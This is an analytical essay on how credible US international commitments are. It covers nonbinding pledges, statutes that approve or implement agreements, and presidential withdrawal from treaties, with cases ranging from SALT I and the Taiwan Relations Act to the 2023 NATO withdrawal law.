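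Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without a vote in Congress. In June 2017, Trump announced that the United States would leave. A country cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect for it, and withdrawal then takes another year. The United States therefore remained a party until November 4, 2020, the day after the election Trump lost. Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 107 days after it had left. When Trump gave notice a second time, in January 2025, the three-year restriction no longer applied, and the United States left a year later.

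The binding exit rules kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for more than three years after Trump first announced he would withdraw, but they did not stop him from abandoning Obama's emissions target in 2017. No other country left in response to the first withdrawal, so the penalty for abandoning the pledge was small.

The United States would probably not have joined the Paris Agreement if its emissions targets had been binding. In 1997, the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate agreement that would seriously harm the US economy or require no cuts from developing countries. Later that year, negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries only, and Clinton never sent it to the Senate. Bypassing the Senate allowed Obama to join the Paris Agreement and made it easy for Biden to rejoin. But it also gave other governments good reason to expect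 an American climate pledge to last only while the party that made it holds the White House.

### When a promise without a vote works

A pledge sometimes lets a president act on an opportunity that would pass during treaty negotiations. On September 27, 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps eight days later. The Soviet Union dissolved that December. Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons, but the pledges did not provide for inspections, and American officials later accused Russia of failing to keep some of its promises.

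Secrecy can also make a bargain possible. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, President Kennedy privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, and he did so the following year. A public promise might have angered American allies and voters, and a debate in Congress would have made the promise public. However, Hathaway points out that it is hard to build political support for a deal made behind closed doors. This matters little if the president can carry out the promise within months, as Kennedy did, but a long-term promise needs that support.

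Governments can also revise these arrangements without returning to a legislature. This is useful when the subject changes quickly, but the features that make an arrangement easy to revise usually make it easy to leave.

Pledges can last without legal force if each side keeps its promise because the other does. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 units a year to each government. A government that cheats gets 5 a year until the other side notices, and 1 a year after the arrangement collapses. If the other side notices after a year, the cheater gains 2 in that year and loses 2 in every later year that the arrangement would have lasted. A government that expects more than one such later year does better by keeping its promise. If cheating goes unnoticed for three years, the cheater gains 6, so keeping the promise is better only if the government expects more than three further years of cooperation.

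Reciprocity therefore works best when each side can quickly detect cheating and expects the arrangement to last. Inspections helped detect cheating under the 2015 Iran deal, but the 47 senators gave Iran reason to doubt that the deal would last. Legislative approval can help by making a reversal less likely, but it is unnecessary when both governments already expect to keep cooperating.

### What Congress is told

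Nonbinding agreements have become very common and now include many of America's most important promises. Nixon quotes Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway's finding that most of the consequential agreements of the last three administrations they studied were nonbinding. Bradley and colleagues found that the government had not monitored these agreements centrally or reported them systematically to Congress. They counted more than 3,000, but this omits many. When the three scholars sued for records, the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 nonbinding agreements of its own. Most of these may be routine, but Congress has little way to tell because the reporting law exempts them.

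Even the promises that the law covers often reach Congress late. According to Hollis, the State Department was late in reporting 90 of the 311 agreements and instruments in GAO's audit. It reported 25% of the 88 nonbinding instruments late, compared with 30% of the binding agreements. Congress learned of one November 2024 agreement almost five months after officials had concluded it. The department also missed the 120-day deadline for publishing texts and legal authorities about half the time.

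The legal explanations were thin as well. For nonbinding instruments, the department generally used one standard statement citing the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs. In another standard statement, it asserted that carrying out the promises would require no new law or regulation. If this is true, a refusal by Congress to pass a law is unlikely to make the promises fail. But the department had not asked other agencies whether their nonbinding instruments required new legislation, so a foreign government should not put much weight on the statement.

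Late reporting can also harm the foreign partner, which could lose American funding because of an administrative mistake in Washington. In 1988–89 and again in 2005–07, Congress cut off funding for agreements that the executive branch had failed to report on time, until it received the text. Hollis thinks reporting has worsened since March 2025, with the Trump administration declining to publish or explain a wide range of agreements. Legislators cannot object to a promise they do not know about, but they have not agreed to support it either.

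### Trade deals and the 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025, Trump used IEEPA, the law that had helped Carter free the hostages, to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. He then made deals with the European Union, Japan and others. In the EU deal, which Congress did not vote on, the European Union accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports and promised to remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. In exchange, Trump dropped his threat to charge 30%.

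In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The ruling left the trade deals in place but took away much of their value. The Europeans had made concessions to avoid a 30% tariff that Trump had no power to impose under that law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the decision could create uncertainty about the deals, and the European Parliament soon postponed a vote on carrying out Europe's side of its deal.

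Trump responded with a 10% tariff under a 1974 law, which limits such tariffs to 15% and, unless Congress extends them, to 150 days. Because this tariff was added to ordinary duties, a European product with an ordinary duty of 8% would face a total of 18%, above the deal's 15% ceiling.

Trump's promise to cut the total tariff on Japanese and European cars from 27.5% to 15% was still worth having after the ruling, because most of the original tariff rested on a 1962 law that allows tariffs on national security grounds, which the ruling did not affect. Congress had not voted on this promise or the others, but it had given the president the power to impose the car tariff and had not given him the power he used for the other tariffs.

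## Statutes as commitments: congressional approval and implementing law

President Trump could keep his promise on car tariffs because an old statute gave him power over them. A statute can approve an international agreement, which gives the president Congress's consent to bind the country, or implement it by changing the rules that officials, companies and courts must follow. Congress can do both in one act, but often does only one. An agreement with plenty of support in Congress may therefore go unperformed because no one has a duty under domestic law to carry it out.

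### An obligation that American courts would not enforce

A self-executing treaty becomes federal law as soon as the United States ratifies it, while a non-self-executing one needs implementing legislation first.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how much can depend on whether Congress has passed a law to implement a treaty. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires police who arrest a foreigner to tell them that they can ask for their consulate to be notified. The United States ratified the convention in 1969 with the Senate's consent, along with a protocol that let the International Court of Justice settle disputes about it. Texas police arrested José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for two murders in 1993 but never told him about this right. He was sentenced to death and raised the point only after his first appeal, which the state's courts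 ruled was too late.

Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Medellín and other prisoners. In 2004 the court found violations in 51 cases and ruled that American courts had to reconsider the convictions and sentences, even if state rules barred late claims. President George W. Bush decided to comply, and in February 2005 he issued a memorandum calling on state courts to carry out the ruling.

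The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Texas could ignore the judgment, although nobody disputed that the United States had an obligation under international law. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The justices read this as a promise of future action by Congress and the president, not an instruction to judges. They noted that the Charter's only remedy for noncompliance is an appeal to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Bush's memorandum couldn't replace legislation, because only Congress can turn a non-self-executing treaty into domestic law. Congress had not done so when Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

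This was an involuntary defection in performance, since the Senate had consented and the president wanted to comply, but neither could make Texas reopen the case. But Bush was less committed to future cases. A week after issuing his memorandum, he gave notice that the United States was leaving the protocol under which Mexico had sued.

The need for implementing legislation depends on who has to act. A president can keep a promise to withdraw American troops by giving an order, but a promise about how state courts or private companies behave usually requires a law that binds them.

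### Hathaway's argument for approval by statute

Hathaway argued in 2008 that an ex post congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve after seeing the text, is a more reliable promise than an Article II treaty, even though a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate. She thought earlier scholars had paid too much attention to the size of the vote and too little to what happens afterwards.

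A non-self-executing treaty needs both the Senate's consent and implementing legislation from Congress. The House of Representatives doesn't vote on the treaty itself, but since a dispute over a British treaty in 1796 it has claimed that it may refuse to fund one. The Senate usually waits for the legislation before consenting, or consents on condition that Congress passes it. This prevents the country from making a promise it can't carry out, but it can also stop the country from joining at all. For example, the Senate gave conditional consent to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, and the United States had still not ratified it when Hathaway wrote.

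With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress can approve the deal and change domestic law in the same act. Suppose a treaty has a 70% chance of winning Senate consent, and the implementing legislation then has a 70% chance of passing. If the president ratifies without waiting for that legislation, the other country has a 49% chance of getting a working agreement and a 21% chance of getting a promise the United States cannot carry out. Suppose instead that a single act covering both steps has a 55% chance of passing. The chance of any agreement falls from 70% to 55%, but every agreement that takes effect comes with the law needed to perform it. A country that must make its own concessions as soon as the agreement takes effect would probably prefer the single act.

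Hathaway also argues that domestic rules Congress enacted can stay in force after a president leaves an agreement. She accepts that a president may be able to end the international obligation by notifying the other country, but a president cannot repeal a statute alone. *Creating Strong International Commitments*, her post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, gives the example of an act that lowers tariffs and prohibits raising them again without a new statute, even if the trade agreement ends. When a president leaves a self-executing treaty, by contrast, its direct effect in domestic law ends too.

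Hathaway argues that presidents may have reason to accept such a restriction because they serve at most two terms and may want an agreement to survive a hostile successor. Congress could go further and forbid withdrawal, though it is less clear that such a ban would hold.

She also doubts that foreign governments would see a congressional-executive agreement as second best, since most use a similar procedure and America's trading partners have accepted these agreements for decades.

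### Implementing laws that end with the agreement

In *Reflections on Treaties' End*, a response to Hathaway on Opinio Juris, law professors David Golove and Marty Lederman broadly support her project and agree that a House that has voted for a deal will probably also vote to carry it out. But they point out that Congress can pass implementing legislation before the president ratifies a treaty, which gives the other country the same assurance. They also think the Constitution requires the House's involvement only for a few subjects, such as spending and criminal law.

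Their reply suggests that the extra reliability comes mainly from the implementing law, which can accompany either a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement. A treaty with such a law is harder to approve than a congressional-executive agreement, but once in force, the two impose the same duties on officials and courts.

Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, argues that a president who can withdraw from a treaty unilaterally can also withdraw unilaterally from a congressional-executive agreement. He concedes that the president may then be "stuck with the implementing legislation" until Congress repeals it. But for most of the 14 free trade agreements that the United States had with 20 countries in 2018, Congress provided that the implementing law would end on the same day as the agreement. For some others, including the North American Free Trade Agreement,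 a 1974 law provided that the agreed tariff rates would stay in force for a year after withdrawal unless the president restored the old ones sooner.

Some scholars think it is unconstitutional to let a president end a statute's legal effect this way. They rely on a 1998 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law allowing the president to cancel individual items in spending bills. Bradley replies that a president who withdraws from a trade agreement is meeting a condition Congress wrote into the law, not canceling the law. Leynov (2023) notes that Bradley also relies on the extra leeway Congress has to delegate power in foreign affairs.

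Congress has a good reason to tie implementing law to the agreement. If the United States left a trade agreement but kept its tariffs low, the former partner could raise its own tariffs and still enjoy access to the American market. The problem would be worse in arms control, where a surviving statute might restrain the United States after its rival had abandoned its own limits. Hathaway's protection against withdrawal therefore suits policies that the United States would be willing to continue alone. Congress would probably want a way to lift a reciprocal limit if the other side cheated, and a president who wanted to leave the agreement might be able to use it.

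### Old authority and later repeal

Few agreements get the kind of vote that Hathaway recommends. In her 2009 article, she identified only nine ex post congressional-executive agreements between 1980 and 2000, compared with 375 treaties and more than 3,000 executive agreements on which Congress did not vote. Most of those 3,000 rested on authority that Congress had granted in advance, sometimes decades earlier. Presidents relied heavily on the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961 for defense agreements.

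Hathaway found that it is almost impossible for Congress to take back this advance authority, because a president can veto its repeal. But the authority to make agreements does not oblige a later president to keep them. Nyarko's finding that treaties outlast executive agreements mostly concerns agreements made under this kind of authority.

Congress can also repeal an approving or implementing statute. While a supporter of the agreement is president, opponents need two thirds of each house to override a veto, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Once an opponent is president, 218 representatives and 51 senators are enough, although a filibuster usually raises the Senate requirement to 60. A partner should not treat a statute as permanent, but the possibility of repeal is no reason to prefer a treaty, since a later statute also overrides an earlier treaty in domestic law.

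### SALT I

In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two arms control agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defenses and had no end date, and Nixon sent it to the Senate. The second, an interim agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Under a 1961 law, any obligation to limit American arms needed either a treaty or legislation. Nixon asked both houses to approve the interim agreement by joint resolution, which has the same legal force as a statute once the president signs it.

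Nixon was not trying to get around a hostile Senate. According to the roll-call database Voteview, the House passed the resolution approving the interim agreement by 330 votes to 7, and the Senate approved an amended version by 88 to 2, well over the two-thirds a treaty needs. In its letter submitting the agreements, the State Department also noted that the interim agreement could take effect only if the ABM Treaty did, so a third of the senators could have stopped both by rejecting the treaty.

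A joint resolution suited the agreement's limited purpose. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a holding action to restrain competition while the two governments negotiated something more complete. The agreement allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, but the administration argued that American advantages in bombers and multiple warheads made up for this. Senator Henry Jackson disagreed, telling colleagues, "You cannot freeze technology" (Congressional Record, 1972).

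Congress added an amendment from Jackson urging the president to seek a later treaty that would not give the United States lower limits than the Soviet Union. In November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed that the next treaty should allow each country 2,400 launchers and bombers. Jackson's amendment was probably only one reason for the equal limits, but the episode fits Martin's idea that legislators can influence a commitment while it can still be changed. By the time of the 1974 meeting, the Soviet Union had also known for more than two years what Congress would object to.

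The resolution did little to ensure compliance. It began by endorsing general principles about avoiding military confrontation, and it created no new duties for companies or courts. None were necessary, because the government could comply by not building more launchers, and each side could count the other's launchers using satellites.

The interim agreement took effect on October 3, 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972), and expired five years later, before the next treaty was finished. Both governments then announced that they would keep to the limits while they negotiated. Congress had approved only the five-year term, so from October 1977 the promise was nonbinding. Both sides still observed the limits, which suggests that reciprocity mattered more than Congress's resolution had.

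### The Taiwan Relations Act

The United States promised to help defend Taiwan in a 1954 treaty that the Senate approved. Either side could leave on a year's notice. In December 1978, President Carter announced that he was ending the treaty without a vote, as part of his decision to recognize the government in Beijing.

Congress could write its own policy into domestic law, even though it could not force Carter to keep the treaty. In March 1979 it passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which kept some of what Taiwan was losing, by 339 votes to 50 in the House and 85 to 4 in the Senate. Carter signed it in April.

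| | 1954 defense treaty | Taiwan Relations Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If Taiwan is attacked | The United States would "act to meet the common danger" | The president must inform Congress, and together they decide how to respond |
| Weapons | A general promise of mutual aid | The United States will provide the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself |
| Legal obligation to Taiwan | Yes, under international law | No |
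| How it can end | The president gave a year's notice | Congress must change the law |

The promise to respond to an attack became much weaker, while the promise on arms became more specific. The act also let trade and other everyday relations continue without an embassy, through a government-funded nonprofit corporation.

This is good evidence for Hathaway's claim that domestic law can outlast an international obligation. But the act was not part of the original agreement. Congress passed it after Carter had decided to leave, and enough members supported it to override a veto. A less popular partner could not count on Congress to do the same.

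The act also affected promises to China. In August 1982, the Reagan administration said in a joint statement with Beijing that it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. The statement was not a treaty, and American officials told Congress that it could not override the act. Sales continued, and Beijing has long complained that Washington did not keep its word. While the act gave Taiwan more reason to trust the United States, it also made a president's promises to China about these sales less credible.

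Even the US assurance to Taiwan in the Taiwan Relations Act has limits. The act lets the president and Congress judge which weapons Taiwan needs, so a president can delay a sale or approve a smaller one without clearly breaking the law. Taiwan also has no practical way to enforce the act in court.

### Nuclear cooperation under section 123

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act is an advance authorization with unusually detailed conditions. American companies cannot export reactors or nuclear fuel to another country unless it has an agreement with the United States, and Congress has specified what the agreement must contain. For example, the partner must accept safeguards, promise not to use American materials in explosives, and get American permission before passing them on to other countries.

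The president submits each agreement to Congress. An agreement that meets all the conditions can take effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. As under the 2015 law on reviewing deals with Iran, 34 senators can save the agreement by sustaining the president's veto of that resolution. An agreement that doesn't meet the conditions needs approval from both houses.

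Before talks begin, a foreign government can use these conditions to learn a good deal about what Congress will support, which most advance authority does not allow. The conditions also give American negotiators the kind of bargaining advantage Schelling described. The law already applies to the private companies that must comply, since they need a license to export.

Hathaway's single act can approve an agreement and still delay its main benefit. In 1985 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with China, one of the nine ex post agreements on Hathaway's list, and Congress approved it that December. In the same resolution, however, Congress prohibited exports until the president certified that several further conditions were met, including some on China's policy toward the spread of nuclear weapons. No president did so until Clinton in January 1998, more than 12 years after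 the signing.

Congress has also changed the conditions after an agreement was in force. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for a nuclear power station at Tarapur, in India, for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that, after a grace period, prohibited nuclear exports to countries like India unless they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, American supplies stopped, and in 1982 the two governments arranged for France to provide the fuel.

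India considered this a broken promise. Many in Congress thought India's test had changed the bargain. Either way, the statute now made it hard for a willing president to keep supplying the fuel. In 2006 Congress let the president exempt India from the inspection rule, which made a new agreement possible.

### What a statute adds at each stage

Approval and implementation help at different stages, and neither helps at every stage.

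| Stage | Approval by statute | Implementing legislation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | Shows that majorities in both houses support the text, but only if they vote after negotiations end | Adds another vote, unless Congress combines it with approval |
| Performance | Makes funding more likely but may create no duties at home | Gives officials, companies and courts rules to follow |
| Exit | Does not by itself stop the president from giving notice | Can keep domestic rules in force, unless they lapse with the agreement |

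Implementing legislation adds most to a commitment's credibility when the government has to control other people's behavior. If a company breaks an export rule, prosecutors can charge it and regulators can refuse its next license. Legislation adds much less when the commitment restrains the president, who directs the prosecutors and can keep military programs secret. Courts often refuse to hear lawsuits over foreign policy, and members of Congress may lack the legal right to bring them. A foreign government worried about a secret American weapons program would therefore gain more from inspections than from a statute forbidding the program.

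## Who can withdraw: presidential exit from approved agreements

The US Constitution sets out how the country makes treaties but contains no rule for ending them. Presidents need the Senate's consent to join a treaty, but recent presidents have left treaties by simply notifying the other parties. Withdrawal is valid under international law if the treaty permits it and the president follows the treaty's procedure, so the dispute over whether Congress must agree concerns only American law. The dispute still matters to other governments because its outcome determines whether a president can abandon a commitment alone.

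Scholars generally accept that the president delivers the notice of withdrawal, but they disagree about who has the authority to decide to withdraw.

### How presidents came to act alone

In 1798, Congress passed a law declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026), for most of the 19th century Congress or the Senate authorized withdrawals, ordered them or approved them afterwards. But in 1899, President McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without asking either. Such withdrawals became more common under Franklin Roosevelt and were eventually the norm.

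Bradley suggests in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III* that the change came partly from the growing number of treaties and the spread of clauses that let one party leave after giving notice. Presidents have ended dozens of treaties since the 1970s, usually without much objection.

The number of treaties that presidents have ended alone makes the practice look more settled than it is, because Congress had little reason to contest most of the withdrawals. Supporters of presidential power often cite a State Department list of these treaties. According to *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026), a Brookings summary of a meeting of lawyers and congressional staff, one participant described research showing that the list consists largely of old naturalization agreements. Supreme Court decisions had already made those agreements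 unenforceable, and the executive branch had consulted a Senate committee before ending them.

### *Goldwater v. Carter*

President Carter's decision to end the defense treaty with Taiwan led to the only case on treaty withdrawal that has reached the Supreme Court. In a 1978 law, Congress had expressed the view that the president should consult it before any change affecting the treaty. When Carter went ahead without its consent, Senator Barry Goldwater and 14 other members of Congress sued.

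A district judge ruled in October 1979 that Carter needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses to end the treaty. An appeals court reversed that decision the next month. With termination due to take effect on January 1, the Supreme Court dismissed the case on December 13 without hearing oral argument.

| Justices | Position |
| --- | --- |
| Rehnquist, Burger, Stewart, Stevens | Dismiss, because this was a political question |
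| Powell | Dismiss, because Congress had not formally opposed the president |
| Marshall | Dismiss, with no reason given |
| Brennan | Rule for Carter, because ending the treaty was part of recognizing Beijing |
| Blackmun, White | Hear full argument before deciding anything |

A political question is one that judges leave to the president and Congress, either because the Constitution assigns it to them or because judges have no legal standard for deciding it. Only four justices thought treaty withdrawal was a political question. Powell wrote that if Congress formally challenged a withdrawal, the Court would have a duty to decide the issue.

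The decision therefore did not establish that presidents can end treaties alone. But lower courts have followed the four justices and dismissed later challenges, leaving each withdrawal in place. Presidents have built up decades of precedent without a Supreme Court ruling that they have the power.

Anyone who sues to block a withdrawal must have standing, which requires a concrete personal injury that a court can remedy. Judges have usually held that a president who bypasses Congress injures the institution, not its individual members. Private citizens rarely lose anything measurable when a treaty ends.

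Harold Koh (2018), a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* that courts could now decide whether a president can withdraw from an approved agreement alone. His main evidence is a dispute over a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem have Israel recorded as their birthplace in their passports. The State Department refused to comply, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that judges could decide whether the law was constitutional. In 2015 it struck the law down because only the president can recognize foreign governments. The court could likewise agree to hear a challenge to a withdrawal and then rule for the president.

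### Who has the power to decide

Those who think the president can withdraw from treaties alone point first to the president's role in speaking for the country abroad. They argue that when a treaty lets its members leave, a president who uses that clause is carrying out the treaty rather than breaking it. They also compare treaties with appointments, since the Senate must confirm a cabinet secretary but the president can dismiss one without its consent. Finally, they argue that because the Constitution doesn't say who can withdraw, a long practice that Congress has mostly accepted can settle the question.

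The American Law Institute's *Restatement*, an influential summary of US law that Bradley helped write, broadly accepts their conclusion. As Just Security explains, the *Restatement* adds two conditions. International law must allow the withdrawal, and neither the Senate's resolution of consent nor an act of Congress may have limited it.

Critics reply that treaties have more in common with statutes than with cabinet secretaries. The Constitution makes both treaties and statutes the supreme law of the land, and a president cannot repeal a statute. Thomas Jefferson concluded in 1801 that only an act of the legislature could end a treaty. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Congress can pass a statute over a president's veto but cannot make a treaty without the president.

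Koh proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement requires about as much participation by Congress as joining it did. Under this principle, a president could end a sole executive agreement alone but would need Congress's participation to leave an Article II treaty or a congressional-executive agreement. Koh argues that the Constitution's silence on withdrawal does not favor the president, because the two branches share power over foreign affairs. He gives little weight to withdrawals that Congress did not care about, and notes that lawyers in the Goldwater case disagreed over whether there had been more than three contested withdrawals in American history.

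Koh also wants Congress to take part in leaving the Paris Agreement and the 2015 Iran deal. This is hard to reconcile with his mirror principle, because Congress did not vote to approve either. He reasons that Congress had supported climate diplomacy in general and had given the president the sanctions powers used in the Iran deal.

Hessel, in *Founding-Era Jus Ad Bellum and the Domestic Law of Treaty Withdrawal*, reaches a similar conclusion from 18th-century law, under which leaving a treaty counted as breaking it and gave the other country a just cause for war. Since the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, Hessel infers that the framers expected Congress to have a role in withdrawal. The argument seems weaker for modern treaties that expressly allow members to leave.

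Bradley argues that presidents can also withdraw from congressional-executive agreements on their own, because simple majorities in both houses should not protect an agreement better than two thirds of the Senate protects a treaty. Practice supports him, at least for some agreements. President Reagan, for example, withdrew the United States from UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, which it had joined under a statute. If Bradley is right, a president can end either kind of commitment alone, even though the two require different legislative approval at the start.

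The most important disagreement is over whether Congress can restrict withdrawal. Bradley thinks it can, by statute or through a reservation that the Senate attaches when it consents. But in 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the executive branch has traditionally treated as binding, claimed that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, this appears to have been the first time the executive branch publicly made that claim.

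### Four withdrawals

Since 2001, presidents have used this power to withdraw from arms control treaties and the main climate treaty. Congress did not vote to approve any of the withdrawals below.

| Treaty | Senate approval | Notice of withdrawal | Date of exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972, by 88–2 | December 2001 | June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988, by 93–5 | February 2019 | August 2019 |
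| Open Skies Treaty | 1993 | May 2020 | November 2020 |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 1992, unanimously | February 2026 | February 2027 |

The size of the majority that had approved the ABM Treaty did not stop President George W. Bush from withdrawing from it. He wanted to build missile defenses that the treaty prohibited. The French president and the German chancellor were among those who expressed concern. When 32 members of Congress sued, a district court dismissed their case, relying on the four justices' opinion in *Goldwater*.

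The INF Treaty shows why governments want to be able to leave treaties. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of violating the treaty, which Russia denied, and the Trump administration withdrew after several more years of fruitless complaints. If withdrawal had required a vote, a minority in Congress might have kept the United States in a treaty that the administration believed Russia was breaking. Congress might equally have approved the withdrawal, since both Democrats and Republicans accepted the accusation.

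The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In 2019, Congress passed a law requiring the president to notify it 120 days before telling the other members that the United States was leaving. President Trump told them on May 22, 2020, without waiting the 120 days, and the country left six months later. If he had notified Congress that day and then waited, the withdrawal would not have taken effect until March 2021, and President Biden could have canceled it after taking office in January. The Office of Legal Counsel declared the waiting period unconstitutional. Some members of Congress protested, but Congress took no formal action.

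The climate withdrawal began on January 7, 2026, when the Trump administration announced that it was leaving more than 60 international agreements and organizations. Its memorandum defined withdrawal from UN bodies as ending participation or funding, which left some doubt about whether the United States would formally leave the climate convention. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) recorded a formal withdrawal on February 27. Under Article 25, a country that has belonged to the convention for three years can leave on a year's notice. The United States therefore remains a member until February 27, 2027, when it will become the first country to leave.

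The domestic legal basis is the usual one, that the convention permits withdrawal and Congress has not prohibited it. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, note that Congress has continued to fund some of the convention's work but doubt that courts would intervene. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, has called the withdrawal lawless.

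### The law on leaving NATO

In December 2023, Congress passed the first law that forbids a president to withdraw from a treaty unilaterally. The president may not withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, or suspend American membership, without the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The law also prohibits spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires at least 180 days' notice to congressional committees. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, was one of its two lead sponsors.

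Rubio, now secretary of state, said during the war with Iran in spring 2026 that the United States would have to reexamine its relations with NATO (Al-Monitor, 2026). Trump was angry that the allies had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz. He said he was "absolutely" considering leaving (Council on Foreign Relations, *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?*, 2026). He has not given notice of withdrawal, and senior officials said that autumn that they had "no plans" to abandon the allies (Raufoglu, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push 'NATO Shield' Bill*, 2026).

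If Trump did try to leave, the law would put him in a weaker legal position than Carter had. In a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Trump would have to show that the Constitution gives the power to withdraw to the president alone. The Biden administration's choice not to question the law's constitutionality when Congress passed it could count against him.

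The harder problem is finding someone who can sue. Participants in the Brookings discussion suggested, as possible plaintiffs, companies with NATO contracts and the Americans whom NATO employs directly, perhaps fewer than 100 people. Large defense contractors would have a clear injury but little desire to fight the administration in court. An early Senate version of the law would have created a process for authorizing a lawsuit on behalf of either house, but Congress dropped that process from the final text. Either house could still try to authorize a suit if a majority were willing to confront the president.

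The NATO Shield Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House on September 24, 2026, addresses part of this problem. It would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal, and it would end any action to withdraw after 30 days unless Congress approved it. It would also speed up court review.

The allies could cite limits in American law to contest a US withdrawal from NATO. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention lets a state challenge its own consent to a treaty if it gave that consent in obvious violation of a fundamental domestic rule. Some participants in the Brookings discussion asked whether NATO could apply similar reasoning to a notice of withdrawal. This argument would be much stronger if an American court ruled the notice unlawful.

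None of this would force a president to defend an ally. The 2023 law deals with withdrawal and does little to make a president carry out the treaty. The treaty requires few specific actions, so an administration could remain a member while leaving important posts empty or blocking joint decisions. European governments reportedly worry more about this than about formal withdrawal.

### Whether a president can rejoin

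Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *Rejoining Treaties* that if one president can withdraw from a treaty without the Senate, another may be able to rejoin it without a new Senate vote. She thinks the Senate's original resolution of consent usually remains valid. A president could instead ask the Senate again or try to rejoin through some form of executive agreement.

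Galbraith first points to the wording of the Senate's resolutions, which typically does not limit its consent to a single period of membership. Presidents also ratify treaties years after the Senate has approved them, so consent does not expire when a new Congress meets. The United States has left and rejoined both UNESCO and the International Labor Organization under the original authority from Congress. Finally, Galbraith argues that a president who withdraws alone should not be able to erase a decision that two thirds of the Senate made.

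Stephen Rademaker objected that this would expand the president's power at the Senate's expense. He also asked whether a president could reappoint officials whom the Senate had confirmed under a previous administration. In *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty*, Galbraith (2021) replied that the Constitution treats appointments differently. She thought presidents would have even more power if they could end treaty commitments that their successors could not restore.

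The theory that a president can rejoin a treaty on the strength of the Senate's original consent remains untested. Galbraith knew of no case in which the United States had rejoined an Article II treaty, and Scientific American reports that some legal experts doubt that the Senate's consent lasts forever. The Senate or Congress could also revoke or override that consent. Biden did not rejoin the Open Skies Treaty, and Russia left it in December 2021.

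The climate convention would be an easier test, because a returning country becomes a member 90 days after filing its papers. If a president elected in 2028 relied on the Senate's 1992 vote, the United States could rejoin the convention and the Paris Agreement within about 120 days of the inauguration. A treaty between two countries is harder to restore, because the former partner has to agree and may demand better terms. Even where rejoining is easy, it restores the commitment without giving other governments much reason to expect the next president to keep it.

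### What remains of the promise

A president can withdraw from a treaty alone, even when joining it took 67 votes in the Senate. The vote may still work as the signal in Martin's model, but it is evidence only about the president who sought it, since later presidents did not have to make the effort of winning it.

For a long-term promise, protection against withdrawal by later presidents could matter more than better information about the current one. Suppose the other country is 75% confident that the current president will stay in a treaty, and ratification raises that to 95%. Suppose also that each of the next two presidents has a 30% chance of leaving. Ratification then raises the treaty's chance of surviving all three presidents only from 37% to 47%. If withdrawal also required a vote in Congress that failed half the time, each successor's chance of leaving would fall to 15%, and the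 treaty's chance of surviving would rise to 69%.

However, requiring a vote to leave would make senators more cautious about approving treaties, so the win-set would shrink. It might also make the United States too slow to respond if a partner cheated.

Defenders of the present system can reply that presidents have reason to hesitate before leaving a treaty, because withdrawal angers allies and may release the other side from its own limits. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never taken effect. But Russia had signed the Moscow Treaty with Bush only three weeks earlier, so the American withdrawal did not prevent a new arms agreement. Later presidents may also bear most of the damage to American credibility. Resources argues that the climate withdrawals will leave other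 countries uncertain about American commitments for the foreseeable future, which would make bargaining harder for a president who wanted to rejoin.

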